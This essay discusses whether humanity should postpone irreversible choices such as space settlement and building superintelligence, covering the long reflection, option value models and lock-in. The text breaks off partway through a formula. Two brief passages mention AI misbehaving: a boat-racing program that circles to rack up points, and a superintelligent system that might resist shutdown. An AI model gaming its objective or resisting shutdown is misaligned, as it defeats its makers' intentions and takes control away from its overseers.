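# Whether humanity should delay irreversible decisions to deliberate before acting

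## The proposal to postpone irreversible choices

Some philosophers have proposed that humanity postpone certain very large, irreversible decisions until it has thought harder about what it wants. One of these decisions is who may claim the resources of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. Lawyers still argue about what that means for a company that mines one, and the major powers have never agreed on how to share the asteroids, let alone other stars.

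Rules for dividing up the universe are easy to come up with. Whoever arrives first could keep what they find, or governments could auction claims. In *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from September 2018, MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, raised the idea of splitting the universe into ten billion equal parts, one per living person, and letting people trade. Each part would contain perhaps a thousand galaxies. He expected a pretty good outcome but doubted that it was the best available, because if one way of using all that matter really is better than the rest, many owners might not find it.

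Whichever rule came first would be hard to replace. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* argues that if conflict broke out in a distant region, the authorities probably could not respond soon enough to make a difference. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, makes a similar point about central enforcement of contracts and property. The worry is also moral, because almost every past society made serious moral errors, slavery among them. The essay *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that a civilisation that settles space while making such an error could copy it across the universe for good. Someone who is unsure of the right rule therefore has a reason to leave the matter open for a while.

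An irreversible decision is a choice that people cannot undo later, or can undo only through sacrifices nobody would accept. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or holders of power persist for a very long time and resist change. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when people may learn more before they make it. Deliberation means thinking, learning and talking with others to decide what to want and what to do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains, and it is the main reason people who write about the subject now consider it urgent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists space resources, a permanent world government and the legal rights of digital beings as matters that could become locked in once AI matches human abilities in general. It also describes one possible response, which is to change when lock-in happens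 by deliberately postponing irreversible decisions or bringing them forward.

### Three kinds of delay

People who want to slow something down can want quite different things, and the word "pause" tends to cover all of them.

A safety pause stops work on a technology, or keeps it from release, until it passes some technical test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. For AI, the problem of getting it to do so is close to what MacAskill called the control problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. His example was a program whose makers wanted it to win a boat race but told it to score points. It drove in circles because that scored the most points.

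A decision pause begins with a working technology and ends when some body with authority decides whether to use it and for what. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes an example in which the country leading in AI builds human-level AI that reliably does what its developers intend. That country then invites every other country to a convention and gives the delegates a month to write a constitution for the world that follows. They would have to decide how to allocate space resources and what rights AIs should have.

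The long reflection is a proposed period, after humanity has made itself reasonably safe, in which people avoid irreversible choices and work out what is of value. It concerns a whole civilisation rather than a particular technology, and it is not obvious what result or vote would end it.

Mixing these up leads to bad arguments. Evidence that an AI system is safe to release answers someone who asked for a safety pause, but it doesn't help decide who should own the asteroids that the system helps to mine. Doubts about 10,000 years of moral philosophy are not a reason against waiting six months for a test result. MacAskill said in 2018 that he was by far the most worried about the broadest of these problems, where society ought to be heading, because he expected that hardly anyone would even ask the question. He admitted that he was probably biased.

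### From ten thousand years to no fixed length

MacAskill gave an early public account of the long reflection in January 2018, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, introduced the conversation with the example of Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of international cooperation who also thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked races by moral worth. They argued that if such an able thinker could be so wrong, people today are probably wrong about something comparable.

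The second strand of MacAskill's argument in the interview was about coordination. People disagree about what an ideal future looks like, so they need a goal that people with very different values can all accept. He proposed a condition in which the risk of extinction is basically zero, humanity has vastly more intelligence and empirical knowledge than now, and it holds off for tens of thousands of years on moving to the stars or building civilisation in any one particular way. Maybe ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. He argued that this is a small share of the billions of years that humanity or its successors may be around. Ten thousand years out of one billion is one part in 100,000, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

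In his September interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill raised the figure to "perhaps" a million years and compared it with the hundred trillion years before the stars burn out. A hundredfold change within eight months suggests that both numbers were illustrations of how short the delay would be compared with the future it protects, rather than estimates of how long the deliberation would take. He thought it very unlikely that humanity would delay in this way, because randomness and economic and technological forces explain more of history than moral argument does, and because billions of people in many nations rarely coordinate so carefully. He gave the eradication of smallpox as an exception.

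The University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute then took up the idea in its *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, which describes a long reflection of perhaps tens of thousands of years and gives "whether to attempt spreading to the stars" as an example of an irreversible decision that might warrant it. The agenda asks whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation where a long reflection would make sense, and how anyone would implement it. It also raises an economic problem. A planner who expects relevant information soon can preserve option value by waiting, but over generations the people who eventually decide may hold values that the planner would reject. The agenda asks when the planner should defer to them anyway. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

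The philosopher Toby Ord gave the long reflection its place in a sequence in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which takes in extinction and also a collapse or a dystopia with no way back. His strategy for humanity, as quoted in *What is existential security?*, has three phases:

1. Reaching existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.
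2. The long reflection.
3. Achieving humanity's potential.

The order follows from simple arithmetic. Ord considered a world that cuts existential risk to 1% per century and keeps it there. It would last 10,000 years on average, which is as long as MacAskill had suggested for reflecting, but its chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe would be only about 37%. A steady risk of 1% per century is therefore too high for a long delay. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90%. *What is existential security?* adds that risk need not keep falling if it starts out tiny, since one chance in 100 trillion per year comes to about 1% over a trillion years.

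Ord's version was milder than MacAskill's in other ways. He guessed that deliberation would be worth centuries or more, with ordinary life and most kinds of progress continuing. People would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each bold and potentially irreversible step, but he did not require deliberation to end in a complete answer.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill emphasised the character of a society more than a set period of reflection. He described a "morally exploratory world", in which many ways of living compete and people's free choices let the best societies win out over time. The reviewer for Prospect thought this the right response to the danger of lock-in, since it relies on broad dispositions such as reason and empathy rather than on one political or religious morality. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility that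 moral progress is a random walk and the present owes its better values to luck, in which case a thousand years of further reflection might lose them. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not a random walk in general, since many forces act on culture and on what people believe. But he would also have to show that these forces will improve values during the reflection itself, which depends on how people organise it.

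Other writers have since proposed the same delay, but with help from superintelligence. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues for using it to plan carefully before anyone settles space. Such planning could find good options that are not obvious, catch errors on the scale of slavery, and keep competition between settlers from destroying most of the value at stake. The essay holds that careful thought can improve decisions whether or not there are objective moral truths.

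### Viatopia

MacAskill (2026) presented the latest version of the proposal in January 2026, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*. He introduced the term viatopia (roughly "by way of this place") for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compared it to education for a teenager who has no idea what to do in life and to high ground for lost hikers, since both are useful before the destination is known. The long reflection becomes one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. He now considers it unwise to assume that the period must be long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking in a short time, although how far AI could shorten it is disputed.

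MacAskill contrasted the idea with two alternatives. Utopians work out an ideal end-state and aim for it, but their record is bad, because each generation has designed perfect societies that its descendants found repellent. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem and then the next. He had more sympathy for them, but thought a transition to superintelligence would bring too many huge problems at once for anyone to rank them without some idea of direction.

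What would such a society need? John Rawls, the political philosopher, used the phrase "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggested an equivalent for whole societies, and offered a provisional list of "societal primary goods":

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and the technology that goes with it
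- enough coordination to avoid war and other contests that leave the parties worse off in total
- the ability to profit from trade
- very low catastrophic risk

He also added conditions that help a society choose its direction. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures should help people get what they value, and the whole structure should be hard to overturn.

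He also defined a viatopia precisely in a note, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go as judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is a society's whole history, so the definition allows for the view that no future reached through a dictator's seizure of power could be near-best, however benevolent the dictator.

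This definition is looser than the list. If extinction counts as worth nothing, a society with an even chance of extinction and of the best feasible outcome would qualify, because its expected value is exactly half that of the best outcome. The list rules out that level of catastrophic risk. For people who reject putting numbers on value, MacAskill offered a stricter version, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version seems closer to what he wants. Members of a society could not easily check whether it meets either version, since the probabilities are those that a much better-informed observer would assign.

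In a comment on the essay, David Mathers asked why people who have so regularly failed to describe utopia should do any better with viatopia. The objection is weaker against some items, since avoiding catastrophe and knowing more serve almost any aim. But a community that wants a small and simple life may not regard abundance or advanced technology as goods, and people who disagree about values also tend to disagree about which arguments are better. Mathers also noted that the essay does not mention concentrations of power or wealth. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought it was wrong to publish a cheerful vision of life after superintelligence because the priority should be to delay the technology until people can make it safe. Katz was in effect asking for a safety pause, which a person could support along with viatopia.

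### How irreversible is irreversible?

All these versions depend on telling reversible choices from irreversible ones, and the line is not sharp. Irreversibility comes in three grades. Some choices are physically impossible to undo. Others could be undone in principle, but undoing them would be ruinous. A third group would be materially easy to undo, but the choice has put people or institutions in a position to block any change. This last grade, political entrenchment, is the weakest form of irreversibility because coalitions break up and rulers die. A choice can also move from one grade to another over time.

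Decisions about space settlement range from reversible to nearly irreversible. A state's hold on the best sites on the Moon is political, and a treaty could end it. But if a probe left for another star at 99% of the speed of light and the people who launched it changed their minds ten years later, a recall signal would need another 990 years to catch up. Even then, the signal would work only if the builders had designed the probe to respond to one.

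How reversible superintelligence is depends on what exactly has happened. Knowledge of how to build it would be close to impossible to withdraw once many people had copies. Running a single system that accepts shutdown is easy to reverse. If hospitals, power grids and armies have come to rely on that system, people can still shut it down, but doing so may be ruinous. If the system resists shutdown and is more capable than the people attempting it, they may have no means of reversal left. Building superintelligence therefore involves several decisions, and an argument for postponing one does not necessarily apply to the others.

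Heritable gene editing is at first less final than it looks, because a population could reverse an edit while few people carry it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Such an edit is permanent for the individual, since no known method could remove it from every cell of a living person. But carriers' descendants could choose embryos without the edit, or perhaps edit it back. Once millions of people carried it, reversal would mean controlling who has children and how, which a decent society would refuse to do. This case is distinctive because human generations take decades, which leaves time to notice a mistake before it spreads.

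Transferring decisions to AI is at first the most reversible of the four, because officials can overrule a recommendation, but it becomes harder to reverse as the officials who know how to do the work retire. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill discussed an extreme form, in which people have obedient AIs running the economy and simply tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that moral questions have true answers. He preferred to have AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while humans keep the judgement, perhaps handing it over gradually over a very long time. The particular problem with the reckless version is that people would also hand over the decision about whether to take the order back.

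### Lock-in escape velocity

Testing one decision at a time can miss cumulative effects. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that small changes, none of them final, can add up to an irreversible one. MacAskill described a related process, which he named "lock-in escape velocity", in which people who already hold power make the decisions. His example, in Forethought's essay on bootstrapping, is a world government whose leaders can make it very probable that they stay in power for 10 years. In those years they find ways to make another 20 very probable, during those 20 they develop the means to secure 40 more, and so on. Each term has to give them only enough control to secure the next, so they never need a method for ruling forever.

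The depth of control can grow in the same way as its duration, without anyone having a grand plan. A group might at first ensure only that it holds office, and later fix particular laws or values in place. Or the whole world might agree to a minimal set of norms, which then lead step by step to much more.

The story depends heavily on how likely "very probably" is. Suppose the rulers have a 95% chance of holding on through each term, and each term is twice as long as the last, starting at ten years. Ten terms would cover 10,230 years, and the rulers would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. That chance is alarmingly high, but it falls with every further term. For the lock-in to last indefinitely, the risk of losing power has to shrink from term to term, the same condition that Ord's arithmetic sets for existential security. Technology that lets rulers monitor and control more would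 help them meet this condition.

MacAskill concluded that the point of no return can come well before anyone has the means to rule permanently. He thought it likely that a group could already reach escape velocity, given how soon AI with general human abilities may arrive. A ten-year arrangement can therefore deserve the caution that people usually reserve for a permanent one, if those ten years give its beneficiaries the power to renew it. In the benign version of this process, a short pause gives people time to see that they need a longer one.

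### Could one country shut the others out of space?

Researchers have tried to quantify such a lead in the case of access to space. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, a Forethought study from late October, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) asked whether the first country or company to make productive use of space could keep everyone else from following. Industry on Earth will eventually hit limits, such as those set by its own waste heat, and certain orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground. A country or company with sole access to space might eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate everyone else without effective opposition.

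Stone and colleagues distinguished two methods. In soft lock-out, the leader uses no force but takes scarce assets, for example by filling the best orbits with data centres or occupying the best lunar sites, so latecomers have to pay more for a comparable presence. They put the extra cost at about $49–73 billion on a build of roughly $1 trillion, or 5–7%, which would hardly stop a determined rival. In hard lock-out, the leader uses interceptors stationed in orbit to shoot down rockets as they leave the Earth. They estimated that a leader could set up a system to attempt this for about $150–390 billion, and run it over 20 years for $0.6–1.6 trillion. The United States is already pursuing a missile defence of similar capability, Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

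The difficulty is therefore keeping the system working, rather than paying for it, while rivals try to swamp it with rapid launches, destroy it with anti-satellite weapons or threaten war on the ground. The authors' final estimates were about 10% that space merely mirrors the balance of power on Earth, about 85% that it gives one side a large lead from which a well-resourced follower could still recover, and about 5% that it allows a lock-out that confers a decisive advantage.

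These are judgements, and the cost figures assume that rivals keep launching from today's fixed sites. Recent events make the capability more plausible but don't settle whether anyone would use it. On 14 September 2026, the US Air Force Secretary announced that the United States has space control weapons in orbit, but declined to say what kind or how many. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) responded in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* that the advantage will go to whoever has the industry to sustain launches through a long fight. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Parrack, who also worked on the lock-out study, expects the United States to build the means of excluding others but not use them.

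On these estimates, the question of who may claim space would probably stay open for some time after the first serious move, but mainly for great powers. A follower with ample resources could make up the lead in the 85% case. Most countries could not afford a trillion-dollar space industry, so for them the 85% case might be as final as the 5% case.

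## What waiting is worth

The case for postponing irreversible decisions rests on a result that economists first worked out for land and roads. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop or preserve a piece of wild land and expects to learn more about what each option is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners usually handled uncertainty by replacing each unknown quantity with its average. Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

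The mistake comes from treating the two choices as equally reversible. The planner can keep the forest and still build the road in ten years, but cannot get the old forest back after building the road.

### The two-period model

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the simplest version. In the first period a planner either develops the land (1) or holds off (0). B1 is the benefit in that period. B2 is the benefit in the second period, and it depends on an unknown, θ, which the planner learns just as that period begins. E[…] stands for an average weighted by probability. Developing now settles both periods, so it is worth

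V(1) = B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)]

A planner who holds off can pick the better option after learning θ, so holding off is worth

V(0) = B1(0) + E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}]

A planner who forgets about the learning would pick whichever option looks better on average today, and would value holding off at only

W(0) = B1(0) + max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]}

V(0) is never smaller than W(0), because a planner who has learned θ can ignore it. The difference is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the decision. Arrow and Fisher named this difference quasi-option value. They added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for something else, which depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Many economists have since dropped the prefix.

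An act with positive expected value can therefore be worth postponing. Positive expected value means only that acting now is better than never acting. Acting now may still be worse than waiting for more information and acting only if the news is good.

Businesses face the same choice, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $100. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its plan is worth about $295 today. Fisher proved that the same formula applies to wild land. He pointed out that the option to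 postpone has value only if the firm learns something by waiting and is still free to act on what it learns.

### A worked example

Suppose a civilisation is considering an irreversible step, such as sending out probes to settle other stars. It believes the step has a 0.6 probability of being good, worth +100, and a 0.4 probability of being bad, worth −100. Never taking the step is worth 0. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so if the civilisation had to choose today, it would go ahead.

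Suppose waiting loses 10 units of value. If deliberation then reveals the truth, the civilisation takes the step only if it is good, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Before subtracting the loss from waiting, the civilisation can expect 60 with full knowledge, compared with 20 without it. The option value is the difference, 40, so the civilisation should be willing to wait if the loss is below 40.

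Real deliberation is sometimes wrong. Let p be the probability that it gives the right verdict, and assume that p is the same whether the step is good or bad (a biased adviser would break this assumption). A civilisation that follows the verdict gains 60p on average from good steps and loses 40(1 − p) from bad steps taken by mistake. Subtracting the loss from waiting leaves an average gain of 100p − 50, which is better than acting now only if p is above 0.7.

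The 0.7 threshold has two parts. The civilisation is already 60% confident that the step is good, so a process that is right 60% of the time would not improve its decision. The remaining 0.1 makes up for the loss from waiting, which is 10 out of a stake of 100. If p is between 0.6 and 0.7, the verdict is worth following once it exists but was not worth waiting for.

If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the same rule holds for any starting confidence above one half. The reliability of deliberation, p, has to exceed present confidence by more than the loss from waiting divided by the stake. Someone who is 95% sure that the step is good would need p to be above 1.05, which is impossible, and should act now however wise the deliberators are. If the stakes are ten times larger and the loss from waiting is still 10, the threshold in the original case falls to 0.61. This is why people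 who think the future could be enormous find waiting attractive. But if the loss from waiting grows in proportion to the stakes, the threshold stays the same.

### What has to go right during the wait

The example assumes that the civilisation learns something, that the people in charge later act on it, and that the option is still there when they do. *For A Deep Reflection* and similar proposals depend on all three.

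Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for something like the price of a product, but less safe for space settlement, where some of what people want to know may come only from trying it. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that each step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain of argument with no test against the world is likely to end in a bad mistake, and wanted reflection to go on alongside expansion. A possible compromise, which *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* describes, is to try a smaller or more reversible version first. A settlement on Mars would teach people something about how distant communities govern themselves while remaining within radio contact, though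 it wouldn't settle what should be done with other galaxies.

Knowledge is also useless if the people in charge ignore it. Suppose deliberation reveals the truth, but they follow it only with probability m. If they would otherwise take the step anyway, perhaps because too many companies have already invested in it, waiting is worth 10 + 40m, which beats acting now as long as m is above 0.25. If they would otherwise do something harmful, worth −50 on average, waiting is worth 110m − 60, and m has to be above about 0.73 for waiting to be better.

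Finally, the option may disappear during the wait, because a rival takes the step first or a catastrophe leaves nobody to take it. Suppose the option survives the wait with probability s, and losing it is worth 0. With perfect deliberation, waiting is worth 60s − 10, so s must be above 0.5 for waiting to be better than acting at once. In Ord's example of a steady existential risk, humanity had only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If acting at once would have avoided that risk, reflecting for that long would be the worse choice even if it was certain to find the truth.

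Small shortfalls in the accuracy of deliberation and the option's chance of survival can together make waiting worse than acting now. If deliberation is right 80% of the time and the option is sure to survive, waiting is worth 30. If deliberation is perfect but the option survives with probability 0.7, waiting is worth 32. Either value justifies the delay. With both shortfalls, waiting is worth 18, so the civilisation should act now.

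These calculations treat waiting as a single decision. A real government would decide again every month whether to keep waiting, with new evidence about how well the deliberation was going.

### Irreversibility in the precautionary principle

Environmental law has used similar reasoning for decades. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" a project would involve, and courts have required agencies to study the effects before making such commitments. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

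*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that, in one sense, every loss is irreversible because time runs only one way. If someone plays tennis instead of working, they can't get that afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Delay causes irreversible losses too, so calling a step irreversible isn't enough to show that people should postpone it.

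Sunstein thought that environmentalists who stress irreversibility have one of two ideas in mind. The first is option value, which his earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), turned into a rule: when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The second is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from anything that might compensate for them. Such losses need not be infinitely bad, but putting them on a single scale with money leaves out something that matters. The +100 and −100 of the worked example reflect the first idea. Someone who objects to taking apart the Moon for building material because there is only one probably has the second in mind, and more information about the Moon's market value would not answer the objection.

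The philosopher Manson (2007) distinguished three senses of "irreversible" in writing on precaution (thermodynamic, medical and economic) and asked whether each only describes the world or also makes a value judgment. The answer matters for any agreement to avoid irreversible steps. If a choice counts as irreversible because nobody would accept the sacrifices needed to reverse it, people have to judge which sacrifices are acceptable. Those who disagree about values will also disagree about which choices the agreement covers.

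Keeping options open can require acting early. Sunstein contrasted "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and argued that climate change may call for acting first, since greenhouse gases can stay in the air for centuries. Cutting emissions early costs money but leaves later generations with more choices. A civilisation that wants to keep its options in space open might likewise have to do a lot now, starting with an agreement among those able to launch probes.

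Arrow and Fisher's economic argument is secure for all-or-nothing choices, but less so when a planner chooses how much to do, because other effects can then work in the opposite direction. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, looked for the conditions under which classical economics justifies the precautionary principle. In a separate book chapter, they concluded that the link from more uncertainty to more flexibility has a weak economic basis, partly because people who face a more uncertain future may also want to pass more wealth on to it, and building up that wealth can mean doing more of the risky activity now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. So the model is a clearer guide to whether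 to launch the first interstellar probe than to how fast to expand an existing programme.

### From facts to values

The unknown θ can be a moral question as well as an ordinary fact, such as the price of widgets. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, their ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly.

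*For A Deep Reflection* gives a case that closely matches the worked example. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level views instead add up how far each life's welfare is above or below some threshold, so lives below it reduce the total. A universe with an enormous number of barely happy minds could be wonderful on the total view and terrible on a critical-level view. Someone who has 60% confidence in the total view and 40% in a critical-level view, and who thinks the stakes are equal, is in the same position as the civilisation deciding about its probes. Learning more about the minds would not help, because both views agree on how happy they are.

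The same arithmetic applies, but two of its inputs are harder to supply. Using +100 and −100 assumes that an outcome is about as good according to one moral view as it is bad according to another, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. It is also harder to check p. A firm that waits a year can look up the price of widgets, but a civilisation that spent a thousand years on moral argument would have no independent way to check its answer, even if most people agreed on it.

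Whether a verdict is "right" depends on the standard used to judge it. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz measured the future against idealised values, which are the values people would hold after some specified process of reflection. But people would choose different processes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted that some would want to become much smarter and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would rather keep roughly their present moral intuitions and learn more facts. The same public deliberation could be very reliable by the first group's standard and poor by the second's.

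The economic model assumes that one planner decides in both periods, but the people who delay a decision may not be the ones who eventually make it. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* observed that the argument works best for a single person keeping their own choices open, and that even then the person might become selfish or lose their ideals. Humanity is a much less reliable successor to any one person, and the commenter expected it often to choose the exact opposite of what that person would want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz were more hopeful. They argued that if someone cares only about X, and later generations care equally about X, Y and Z, those generations might still produce more X than the person could, because they would know so much more about the universe. That seems right when the aims are compatible. If Y gets in the way of X, extra knowledge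 could make things worse when the people who have it also want Y.

### The objection about future decision-makers

The best-known objection to moral option value is that there is least of it where people need it most. Writers developed this objection in response to an argument that option value might give us reason to prevent human extinction even if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad. According to that argument, if humanity survives and the future turns out to be bad, later generations can still choose extinction, whereas extinction cannot be undone.

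Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, replied that later generations could use this option only if they were both able and motivated to change course. Such generations would be wise, powerful and well coordinated, and would probably have made a good future already. Bad futures come mainly from powerful people who are unwise or unable to cooperate, and these people would not use the option. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who expected most future suffering to come from events that accidentally pass a point of no return, rather than from plans people adopt after years of careful thought.

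Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrated the point with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. They gave even odds to each of two moral views and to each of two kinds of people being in charge:

| | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters far more than creating good ones | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good things matters too | −5 | 100 |

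The average of the four cases is −3.75. If reflection showed that the first moral view was right, good people would call off the settlement, so the −10 would become 0 and the average would rise to −1.25. The option is therefore worth 2.5. If whoever was in charge would always stop when the result would be bad, the average would be 25. The option provides less than a tenth of that improvement because it leaves the −100 unchanged. In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the future between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, in arbitrary units, and found an option value of 0.07, which they described as "fairly moderate".

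The essay's argument may apply less to postponing irreversible decisions than to avoiding extinction. One commenter complained that its title should have mentioned extinction, because readers might take it as an argument against keeping options open in general. To end a civilisation that has gone wrong, its members would have to agree to something drastic, whereas to postpone settling space, they only have to keep holding off. One of the essay's own sources supports delay. Anthony DiGiovanni argued that if people spread to other stars before they have reflected together, the distances between them could badly weaken their ability to coordinate afterwards on any moral priority.

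This reply works better for short delays than for long ones. Over six months, most of the people who decide to wait will also make the final decision. Over ten thousand years, any of about 400 generations might abandon the project or take it over, so the objection applies almost in full.

A second reply concerns the −10 in the table, which reflects the belief that good people who settle space for mistaken reasons would still do it fairly well. If their mistake were worth −80, the option would be worth 20, or more than two-fifths of what a dependable power to stop would provide. The result therefore depends on how bad the honest mistakes of decent people can be. The disagreement between the total and critical-level views suggests that they can be very bad, since advocates of either view could, without any malice, fill the universe with something advocates of the other would consider a disaster.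 The objection is strong against someone who mainly fears cruelty or indifference, but much weaker against someone who mainly fears sincere error, which was the concern in MacAskill's original case for the long reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accepted part of this, noting that option value is larger for people whose uncertainty is mostly moral and who trust later generations to be well informed, and disappears for people who doubt that those generations will be altruistic.

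A third reply is that people can improve later decision-makers as well as leave decisions to them. Bostrom's own wording includes improving the ability to recognise value. In the worked example, raising the chance that later decision-makers follow the truth by ten percentage points is worth 4 if they would otherwise just go ahead, and 11 if they would otherwise do harm. But this reply concedes much of the objection, because it means survival and delay are not enough. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a related conclusion, that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority, because people can also influence the long-term future substantially in other ways.

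The objection can also support deciding early. If later decision-makers are likely to be worse than present ones, the present ones do better by their own standards to decide now, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz agreed that in such a case "we would rather decide ourselves". But nearly every generation could have made this argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also observed that people at each stage of moral change tend to regard their own values as obviously correct, so a generation's low opinion of its successors is weak evidence that they will be worse. Evidence about institutions would be more useful. If a government has begun to jail its critics, for example, people have a concrete reason to think that the next decision will be worse.

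## What waiting costs

In the worked example, waiting lost 10 units of value out of a stake of 100. The right number for a real decision depends largely on whose losses count. About 62 million people die every year, so someone who counts only people now alive will put the loss from the delay itself much higher than someone who counts everyone who might ever live, who will put it close to zero even for a delay of thousands of years.

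### Future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that humanity loses an enormous amount of value every year it delays settling space. Stars are already radiating energy into empty space, and nobody can recover it later. He estimated how many lives that energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have sketched but not built, one star could power about 10⁴² computing operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run minds, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them at a time, so a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives of ordinary length.

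Bostrom put this loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second, although dividing his per-century figure by the three billion seconds in a century gives closer to 3 × 10²⁸. For readers who doubt that computers can run minds, he also made an estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favor hurrying. A delay removes only the start of the future, whereas extinction removes all of it. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of delay. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for several billion. He concluded that utilitarians who want to maximize total welfare should make reducing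 existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

By the same arithmetic, 10,000 years of reflection is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by a thousandth of a percentage point, and a mistake if it lowers that chance by the same amount. On this view, nearly all of the downside of waiting comes from what might go wrong in the meantime, and very little from the delay itself.

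The result depends on two assumptions, that value adds up across people and that a life matters equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom thought both could be relaxed somewhat, but the second cannot be relaxed far. If people discount the future at a steady 1% a year, a one-year delay loses 1% of the future's value, about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Avoiding that extra risk would then justify a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

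The meaning of *astronomical waste* has since shifted. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, writers often use it for the loss if humanity never expands or expands badly, rather than for the loss from expanding late.

### People now alive

Bostrom's 2003 essay also considered people who think their obligations are mainly to those who already exist. They have a reason to want advanced technology soon, since it might save people who would otherwise die of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out how strong that reason is.

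Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development have used. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

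(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

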